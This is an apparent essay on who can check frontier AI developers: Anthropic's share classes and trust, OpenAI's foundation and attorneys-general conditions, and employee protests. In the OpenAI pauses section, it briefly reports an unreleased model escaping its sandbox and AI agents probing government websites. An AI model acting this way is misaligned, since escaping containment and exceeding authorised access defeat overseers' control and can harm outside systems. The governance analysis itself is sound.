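*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes spreading control among several partly independent centres, including developers, governments, investors and customers. Each would watch the others and use its own means of influence. The paper defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act.

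It puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a power to stop, which someone has used or tested. If nobody has used or tested that power, the organisation should admit it.

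Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. Before acting on a consequential decision, developers would record who made it and who objected. An independent team inside each developer, paid from a pooled fund, could halt certain training runs, model releases and uses of autonomous agents. Developers would also publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Outsiders would then see whether reviewers were still working through one model's problems while the developer trained the next.

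The paper illustrates these ideas with fifty older examples, from referees to bank supervisors, but does not present them as evidence that the measures will work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

Much of this could start without a new law. A developer can already publish its records and timings, though the paper expects many answers to be fluent and impossible to check. Giving an outsider the power to stop a training run requires at least a contract. New York's banks once supervised one another by contract, through a clearing house that could expel members, before statutory supervision replaced the arrangement. But an AI developer does not depend on its rivals the way those banks depended on the clearing house, and it could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors,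 insurers, cloud providers and customers could make supervision a condition of doing business, but they accept that lasting oversight will need legislation.

The case of the city's phone data would need a law sooner. The developer could name the executive who approved or refused the profiling, but it could not make the agency disclose anything. The paper proposes that defence programmes keep records whose existence is public even when their contents are secret, and it suggests that legislatures make this a condition of military budgets, which would require a law. The proposed supervisor could not stop the profiling, because it could halt only training, releases and autonomous agents. Without a statute against the profiling, the agency could go ahead once a named official had signed for it.

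## How Anthropic's shares and trust divide control

Two small groups have the formal power to block decisions at Anthropic. The seven founders hold a majority of shareholders' general votes, and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors. Other owners, from small savers to Google, can sell their shares or complain, but they cannot outvote the founders. This division of power would matter most if the founders and trustees disagreed about whether a model was safe to release.

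### Five classes of share

Anthropic divides its stock into five classes, which lets it sell a claim on its profits without selling control of its decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
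| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General votes cover all matters put to shareholders as a body, including investors' resolutions and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Class T share does not count in these votes. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) warns against adding the founders' and the trust's powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote.

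Class A holders split 49.9% of the votes, however many shares exist. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally convert to Class A and gain votes. This would reduce the other Class A holders' percentage of the vote, but the founders would still have 50.1%.

The role of Class E shares is less clear. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a plan for staff to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, while Popular AI refers to votes on "specified protections". On ordinary resolutions, staff vote only the Class A shares they own, which carry the same voting power as any other Class A shares.

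### What the listing raised

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Most reports gave the size of the offering as a record $81.3 billion, which covered only the first 980 million shares. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

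AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares at the same price. The two sales totaled $119.5 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and the sellers' portion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the shares in the public offering are about 6% of the company and carry roughly 5% of the general vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, by Zinner's figures, but neither has a general vote.

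Suppliers who own shares have more influence through their contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed such a target, it could lose access to money just when its income was falling. The November sale reduced this exposure slightly, because Google paid about $10 billion for new shares in place of the same amount of conditional financing. Anthropic now has that cash regardless of its revenue. Zinner cautions that the existence of such contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

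Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund can give to charities or support the company's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. Lichtenberg put the fund's holding at about 5% of the company in October, and Vonk puts it at 6.5% after the listing. The holding carries no general votes, so it gives whoever runs the fund no say over the board.

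### Seven founders with one share

A majority of the founders directs the Class F share, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Four founders can therefore decide almost any general vote.

Suppose investors propose that Anthropic release its models sooner, and the founders oppose the resolution. Class A shares carry 49.9% of all votes, so if 90% of Class A votes for the resolution, it gets 0.90 × 49.9%, or about 44.9% of all votes, and fails. It would fail even if every Class A share backed it. Outsiders would struggle to reach 90% anyway, because the founders own more than a tenth of Class A by a rough count.

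The founders lose this advantage if they deadlock. Lichtenberg explains that when no majority of them agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. The resolution in the example would then win 90% of all votes. Seven founders who each vote yes or no always produce a majority, so they could deadlock only if someone abstained or departures left an even number.

Founders leave Founder LLC if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are expelled for "cause". Those who stay keep the whole 50.1%, so if only three were left, two of them could decide a general vote. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Ya Libnan reports that successors may count towards that number, which could make the share last longer. Vonk thinks it could last five years or thirty.

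Public shareholders would then have all the general votes, but they could not replace the board quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, the directors would serve three-year terms in three groups. Investors who wanted new directors could challenge only about a third of the seats each year, and the trust would still choose most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

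A founder with 240 million shares who gave away 80%, as pledged, would have 48 million left, worth about $4 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg estimates that founders could give away 98% of their shares and still have some influence over the company. They may also keep the votes on shares they no longer own. Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities.

### The trustees and their record

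Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was formerly a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, predicted at the time that the listing would put more pressure on the company's unusual governance.

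Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety among the fields trustees are supposed to be expert in, but none of the four trustees whose careers Lichtenberg describes had a career in that field. Trustees with these backgrounds could tell when managers were evading their questions, but they would probably need help from Anthropic's own researchers or outside experts to judge whether a test of a dangerous capability was sound.

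The trustees choose their successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board. So a founder hears about each new trustee in advance, but the notice requirement does not give her a veto.

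Shortly before the listing, Anthropic's charter also required it to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions. As loops reads the charter, the trustees would do this through the directors they elect, and the early notice gives them time to act.

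Most of the trustees' known actions are appointments. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. According to loops, the trust also chose Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, who worked in the Trump White House. A fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, and loops urged the trustees to fill it.

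Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong abilities in cybersecurity. The founders cite it in their letter to investors as an example of slowing down for safety. Ya Libnan describes it as the company's decision and does not mention the trustees. The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will hold back a model when they think it is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether the trustees would hold one back against the leaders' wishes.

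### Who could hold back a model

Executives decide on launches under the board's supervision. Shareholders and trustees do not normally vote on them. According to Popular AI, the prospectus explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company expects them to focus on extreme events and long-range issues, such as whether its leaders have reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

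As chief executive, Dario Amodei could postpone a model for three months, and public investors could not overrule him. In their letter, the founders keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even when that means losing ground to rivals, but they do not commit to using it. Anthropic has also given up some revenue by choosing not to build image and video generators. It told investors that this freed computing capacity for research and safety.

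If Amodei wanted to launch and the trust's directors disagreed, four of the board's seven votes would be enough to stop him. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October, so they would probably examine the evidence before their colleagues. The board could also dismiss a chief executive who defied it, though OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that it is hard to keep a chief executive out when most of the staff object.

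This majority is less secure than it looks. According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If the founders or their allies controlled that approval, the trustees could freely choose only three of the seven directors. With Kreps's seat empty, the board could also have split three to three. The charter that loops read gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, so Amodei could have settled a dispute over his own launch plan.

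The trustees' task would be harder if the directors they elected sided with Amodei. Directors owe their duties to the company and cannot simply take orders from the people who elected them, so the trustees would have to remove enough directors to change the majority and find replacements willing to overrule management. They have the legal power to do this, but a company can release a model in a day, so they would need to hear about the danger well before the launch. The notices that loops lists concern transfers of models and shares, and might not cover an ordinary release to customers.

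The founders have a similar problem if they want to launch over the objections of the trust's directors. They choose three directors and need a fourth vote. Their majority of general votes doesn't give them that vote, because under Delaware law the board manages the company. They would have to persuade one of the trust's directors or get rid of the trust.

### How the trust can be abolished

From the beginning, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers described this "failsafe" for investors in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority would grow over time because the designers thought the company needed a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful.

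Critics focused on the exception. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders might be able to overrule the trustees and that Anthropic had not published enough detail for anyone to be sure. The charter that loops read did not contain the rule. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so the power to remove the trust without its consent had to come from the trust agreement, which was secret.

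Under the rule that NPR described, which came with the listing, all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders must agree. Mowshowitz's view that founders and employees can together overrule the trust fits this rule if employees can supply the votes the founders need.

Who can form a majority depends on which shares count towards it. If the Class F share counts as it does in other general votes, the founders' 50.1% is enough when all seven agree. That would make the shareholder vote a formality, which is a reason to doubt this reading. If only Class A counts, the founders and staff would need some votes from other shareholders. Together they own perhaps a quarter of the company, or near 40% of Class A once Amazon's, Google's and the Public Benefit Fund's shares are left out. A separate vote for Class E would explain why people who have studied the structure keep mentioning employees.

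Roberto Tallarita fears that founders and staff could join forces to abolish the trust if it wanted a couple of months of extra tests on a very advanced model. The founders, who hold a majority of general votes, could then presumably choose the whole board. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, according to KSL, but those provisions give them wide discretion over a launch.

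The best reply is that such an alliance would be hard to assemble in time. It would need every founder's support, and staff who joined Anthropic because they feared dangerous AI might refuse to back it. The trust's directors could order the delay while others were still arguing. A listed company could hardly abolish its main safeguard in private, so the founders would have to explain to customers, regulators and their own researchers why they were removing it during a dispute about safety.

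This reply is strongest when the founders are divided. They have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020, and they work at the company whose plans the trustees would be questioning. If all seven were convinced that the trustees had misjudged a model, the unanimity rule would not protect the trust, and its survival would depend on the other voters. Even without a vote, trustees who knew that the founders were united and the staff impatient could accept a shorter delay rather than risk losing the trust.

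## How OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general limit its investors

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's directors have publicly fought a founder over who runs the company. They lost to Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and two state governments have since helped to rewrite OpenAI's rules.

### The dismissal that lasted five days

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave few details.

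Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any colleague who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to go. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, still has a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees work for his successor. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to use much of its technology, so if the staff had left together, they could have rebuilt much of the business at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above it. Many employees also had a financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

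The episode doesn't prove that a nonprofit board would always lose. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety. If directors could show employees alarming test results, more employees might side with the board.

In May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its first four members, but he left in September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to delay launches.

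### What investors gained in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of its business. Two state attorneys general, who are their states' chief law officers and also supervise charities, could have gone to court to block the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California had authority because it operates and holds charitable assets there.

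Jennings had begun her review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit exists to help. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three campaigners, compares the new structure with the previous one.

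| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security questions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
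| What the attorneys general oversee | The whole business | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's decisions and 20 conditions |

Under the old caps, the first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Since the restructuring, all owners have held ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. When the deal closed, Microsoft held 27% and staff and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

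The foundation gave up its claim to the profits of extreme success in exchange for a much larger share of all other profits. A warrant also gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether this exchange was fair to the public, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the profit caps or the full terms of the warrant.

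Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the foundation for favouring speed over caution. But the warrant depends on OpenAI's share price in 2040, which a three-month delay to one model would hardly affect. Directors would be more tempted to favour speed if they believed the delay could make OpenAI lose its lead permanently.

Investors can also help remove directors, because holders of two thirds of the shares can dismiss up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months. With the foundation holding 26%, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their combined votes to do this without its support. If new share sales reduced the foundation's stake to 20%, they would need about 83%. Investors could therefore remove a director for blocking launches, but the foundation would still choose the replacement.

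### What California and Delaware required

Bonta's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which has 28 clauses. Clause 8 departs furthest from ordinary company law. Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, but on safety and security questions, clause 8 requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission and bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests.

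In the hypothetical three-month launch delay, OpenAI's directors could not count investors' lost revenue as a reason to go ahead. They could still argue that falling behind a less careful rival would damage the mission, or that the mission needs the money. OpenAI says it wants its mission and commercial success to "advance together". A director who believes that could follow clause 8 sincerely and still make the choice investors would prefer.

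Clauses 9 and 11 cover the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A contract must give the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if a model stays within OpenAI's risk thresholds, which helps with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. A board resolution from September 2024 sets out the committee's powers, but Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not published the resolution.

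Under clause 10, the committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information the company's directors regularly get. Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to put a second foundation director in the same position.

Several clauses protect the foundation's control. It appoints every company director through special shares called Class N, which are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create most kinds of new shares that can vote for directors. But the foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and the foundation would then lose these rights.

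The foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense to study a proposed deal. He would have to go to court to stop the deal, because the notice requirement does not give him a veto.

The list does not include model releases. Bonta's office can meet senior company managers every quarter and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI could release a dangerous model between meetings, and Bonta might learn of the problem from the news.

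Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, even if future investors dislike it. But a later attorney general could consent to ending it, or not enforce it.

Delaware provides some protection against that. Jennings secured most of the same commitments separately, so OpenAI could not escape them by persuading California alone. Delaware law also governs the duties of OpenAI's directors, which gives her office a natural role in any dispute about those duties. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

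### Directors with two jobs

When the restructuring closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The foundation's directors are supposed to dismiss company directors who neglect the mission, but most of them would be judging their own conduct. Not For Private Gain points out that if these directors put the company first, their power over appointments would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The structure would then restrain investors without making the public safer.

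The directors also have a lot of influence over what counts as a safety question. Clause 8 covers everything the safety committee does, but a matter that nobody brings to the committee could be treated as ordinary business. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can easily conflict with the mission. The company's board also decides which of its own members are independent.

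OpenAI replies that overlapping boards avoid "fragmented governance". A completely separate board would depend on managers to tell it what was happening, while someone who sits on both boards sees the company's budgets and plans directly.

Clause 8 provides a better defence because, on safety issues, company directors must serve the same mission as foundation directors, so a person on both boards has no legal duty to put shareholders first. The conflict remains for ordinary business and for deciding whether an issue concerns safety or business. The memorandum requires annual training for these directors, which may remind them of their duties but won't settle unclear cases.

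Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's board had given the committee those powers and could have taken them back, but OpenAI has now promised two attorneys general that the committee will keep them. Not For Private Gain still doubts that part-time directors can supervise a company with thousands of employees, and it urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

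### The second separate director

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY would join both boards. The second separate director, Paul Christiano, came in September, about seven weeks before the deadline. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, and he later evaluated frontier models for the US government.

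Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that two foundation directors sit outside the company's board. California's wording is less clear, because clause 14 refers to a "current" foundation director. That could mean someone who was already a director in 2025, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the foundation's board. The difference probably matters little, because Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and Christiano knows far more about AI safety than most of the existing directors who could have made that move.

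If nobody has left since June, nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board too. The two who sit only on the foundation's board probably hold two of the safety committee's five seats, one as chair and the other as a specialist. They cannot outvote the other members, but those members would find it hard to ignore them if both agreed that a model was dangerous.

### Pauses and a delayed model

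In August 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. A month later, it paused training again after its AI agents probed government websites. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

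On 28 September OpenAI delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Beaumont traces the delay to concerns from OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the foundation's committee. The committee is not publicly known to have ever overruled managers who wanted to launch. Its members may have pressed for the delay in private, and managers who know it can halt a release have a reason to act before it does.

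Investors may have wanted caution too, because agents that enter government websites without permission could bring lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI also announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Clause 8 would be properly tested only if managers wanted to release a model that the committee thought unsafe, and holding it back would lose investors money. Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasons, made at the time of each important decision. Those records would show whether the committee had influenced a delay like the one in September.

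### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and donated $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of breaching its charitable trust and enriching themselves. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

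The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a jury of nine took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year deadline, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

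The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict doesn't show that a donor who sued in time would lose. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Unless he succeeds, the attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission.

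### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Later that month, it was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. In September, Altman instead said it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety", Estrada (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

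Both explanations may be true. The report about the valuation came before the training pauses, so safety was probably not the only reason for waiting. EconoTimes reported that by December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

The foundation would keep its power to appoint directors after a stock market listing. But if OpenAI sold new shares, the foundation's percentage stake would fall, and other shareholders could more easily assemble the two-thirds vote needed to remove a director. OpenAI would also have to publish a prospectus, with legal liability for false statements, which could give the public its first full description of the safety committee's powers and the terms of the foundation's warrant.

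## What power workers have had

In 2023 OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman back as chief executive by threatening to quit together. No other protest at an AI developer has involved so large a share of the staff. Since 2018 employees at AI companies have also tried to stop military contracts and end clauses that forbid criticizing the company, with more success against the clauses.

### Project Maven

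In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect objects in drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract expire in March 2019 and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

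The protesters won, but Google lost little revenue because the contract was worth only a few million dollars. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its promise, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI.

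### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Within a week OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. It also released former employees from the promise, except those to whom it had made the same promise in return. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on shares.

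One determined researcher and a news report were enough to make OpenAI give way. The company could do so without losing any revenue, and because it needed to recruit, it would have struggled to defend threatening to take back people's pay.

Staff still had to keep the company's secrets, so a former employee might be free to call it reckless but unable to publish the test results that would prove it. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their "right to warn" letter that June, they said confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving few details of the recklessness they alleged.

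Former employees' later appeals were more effective. In April 2025, twelve of them asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and several also signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring, Fortune reported. The next month, OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware deserve most of the credit.

### The letters and resignations of 2026

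In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They demanded that both companies refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. About 800 people from Google and 100 from OpenAI signed at first, and the total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

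OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. OpenAI said its terms ruled out use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned. She said the limits on these uses "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

Google staff tried again on 27 April with a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to reject all classified work, because Google cannot see how anyone uses its models on a military network cut off from the internet. More than 600 signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a classified agreement the same day, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports.

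Two DeepMind researchers resigned over military work in October, but Google kept its Pentagon contract. Andreas Kirsch said that Google appeared to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews. Sofia Liguori, who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, objected to contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. The BBC found that other staff had left or were preparing to, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

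Several things had changed since Maven. The 4,000 people who signed in 2018 were nearly one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent, Alphabet. The 600 who signed in April 2026 were about one in 300 of around 190,000. The Next Web puts the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars. The Pentagon had also just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a supplier for refusing its terms.

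Liguori did help to change Google's contracts. Hers barred her from criticising the company for life, but she spoke to the BBC anyway. Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and one told the Washington Post that even an unenforceable clause is there "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google told staff that it does not apply the ban to former employees, and it removed the ban from new contracts. Staff want the company to change the old contracts as well.

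### A brief for a rival

On 9 March 2026, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit over its designation as a supply-chain risk. They signed in a personal capacity. One of their employers had just accepted the kind of contract that Anthropic had turned down.

The brief called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power". According to Business Today (2026), its main practical argument was that if the Pentagon was unhappy with Anthropic's terms, it could have cancelled the contract and bought from another company. The signatories also warned that the designation would harm American competitiveness and public debate about AI's risks. They had some interest in the outcome, since the government could also exclude other developers over their terms.

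Anthropic won the first round of that case on 26 March, when Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California granted it a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government. It is hard to say how much the employees' brief helped. OpenAI and Google employees also supported Anthropic in a separate case before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), but that court ruled for the government in September. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), lists their brief among more than a dozen on Anthropic's side.

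### Where leverage comes from and how it goes

An employee's threat to leave matters if the company would struggle to replace them. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people. The threat is more believable when rivals are ready to hire. Microsoft's job offers in 2023 let OpenAI's employees threaten to leave without risking their careers.

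Moving to a rival company helps workers less when the rival does the same work they object to. By May 2026 eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, had agreements to supply AI for classified military networks. An engineer who left Google over its contract could easily find another well-paid job, but most of the obvious employers also supply the military.

Employers can also dismiss people who cause trouble. In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for speaking up about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company called the alleged mishandling a "breach of trust", while the researchers said their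 colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns. Confidentiality terms make such disputes hard for outsiders to judge, because the evidence is often the information the employee was not supposed to share. The dismissals may discourage others from raising concerns even if OpenAI's account is correct.

Automation could weaken staff further. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition from 4,500 Google workers seeking protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026). Google employees said in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had already reduced their bargaining power since Maven. Liguori argues that developers could not withstand a strike, because people have to maintain the models continuously. That is probably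 true now but will be less true as AI takes over more of the maintenance.

### The $44 million average

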